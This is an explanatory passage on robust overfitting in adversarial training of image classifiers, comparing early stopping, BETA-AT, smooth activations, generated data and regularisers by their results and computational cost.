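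RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, tests submitted networks with AutoAttack. *Initial Query*, a page on the researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, includes a copy of its CIFAR-10 table from around 2024. There, the network of Wang and colleagues has a robust error of 29.3% and a clean error of 6.8%. The leading network has a different architecture but also used 50 million generated images, and its errors are 28.9% and 6.7%. Both robust errors are about 5 points below the best result in the table above, and both clean errors are about half those of the CutMix networks. RobustBench counts these networks as using no extra data because the images are synthetic. Generated data reduced error far more than any penalty had, although these networks also differ from the earlier ones in other ways.

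### Changing the attack or the network

Standard adversarial training is a zero-sum game, since the attacker maximises the same loss that the network minimises. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* argues that this gives the attacker the wrong goal. An attacker wants mistakes, and a higher cross-entropy loss does not always mean a mistake. Suppose that an image belongs to the first of three classes, and the attacker can choose between two perturbations:

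| Perturbation | Predicted probabilities | Cross-entropy loss | Classified correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34%, 33%, 33% | 1.08 | Yes |
| B | 45%, 50%, 5% | 0.80 | No |

An attacker who maximises the loss would choose A and fail. BETA-AT instead chooses B, because it looks for the perturbation that puts some wrong class furthest ahead of the correct one. The network is still trained to minimise cross-entropy on the perturbed input, so the attack and training objectives are no longer exact opposites.

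BETA-AT's advantage almost disappears when all methods stop early. The attack's mistaken objective also doesn't fully explain robust overfitting. A better attack produces more useful training examples, but the network could still memorise them.

Another proposal changes the network's activation function, the nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies to its input. ReLU, the usual choice, has a sharp corner at zero, while SiLU is smooth. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, an 18-layer network with SiLU kept its robust test loss low until the end of training, and that loss was lower than a ReLU network's at its best checkpoint. However, loss can improve just because a network is less confident in its mistakes. Smooth activations also do not always prevent overfitting. The wide networks of Rebuffi and colleagues used SiLU throughout, and with random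 crops they still overfitted after the learning-rate cut.

### Where things stood in 2026

Robust overfitting was still a problem in 2026. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, from that year's ICML, describes adversarial training as the most effective defence in practice, and shows that robustness still declines late in plain PGD training. Although the paper studies how to prevent overfitting, its comparison of hard images used the checkpoint from each network's most robust epoch, because later checkpoints would have mixed up images that are hard to learn with images the network had memorised.

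Penalties also did not solve catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of robustness during training with single-step attacks. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) tested an L2 penalty in three runs, and the networks still lost their robustness late in training. Limiting the size of each weight helped partially, but training was unstable and could collapse at any point.

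*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a collapse in which robust accuracy on validation images under ten rounds of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. The training loss showed no sign of this, so a patience rule based on it would have kept the collapsed network.

### What each method costs

In computation, early stopping is the only one of these methods that can save anything. On CIFAR-10 the best checkpoint comes soon after the cut at epoch 100, so someone who knows this can halt a 200-epoch run about halfway. The regularisers generally need the full run, and often more:

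| Method | Extra computation | What the user must choose |
|---|---|---|
| L1 or L2 penalty | Almost none per run | Strength, with a full run for each value |
| Weight perturbation | About 8% | Size of the perturbation |
| Distillation | Training the teachers, and running them during training | Teachers and their checkpoints |
| CutMix with averaging | Almost none per epoch, but 400 epochs | Length of the average |
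| Extra unlabelled images | Twice as much per epoch | Source of images and labels |
| Generated images | Training a generator and producing the images | Generator and number of images |

Weight perturbation adds little computation, because ten-step PGD training already needs eleven gradient computations per update and perturbation adds only one more. Penalties appear to add even less, but tuning them takes a lot of computation. Rice and colleagues tried six strengths of L2, which took 1,200 epochs of adversarial training in total, and the best resulting network performed worse than one that had needed little more than 100 epochs. Rebuffi and colleagues needed about two and a half hours on 32 specialised processor cores to train each 28-layer network, and they trained two networks for every setting.

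Early stopping needs held-out images, but so does tuning any of the alternatives. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 images, 2% of the training set, and a user could choose a penalty's strength with the same images. Replacing early stopping with a regulariser therefore saves held-out data only if the regulariser's settings carry over from earlier work. Wu, Xia and Wang found some evidence that they do for weight perturbation, since the ranges of perturbation sizes that worked for PGD training and TRADES overlapped.

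The main drawback of stopping early is lower clean accuracy. The stopped network in the 2020 comparison misclassified 18.2% of unaltered images, compared with about 16% for the networks that trained to the end with a penalty. This is partly because clean error can keep falling after robust error has started to rise. Users who care about both errors may prefer weight perturbation, or CutMix with averaging on a large network, since these lowered robust error with little or no loss of clean accuracy.
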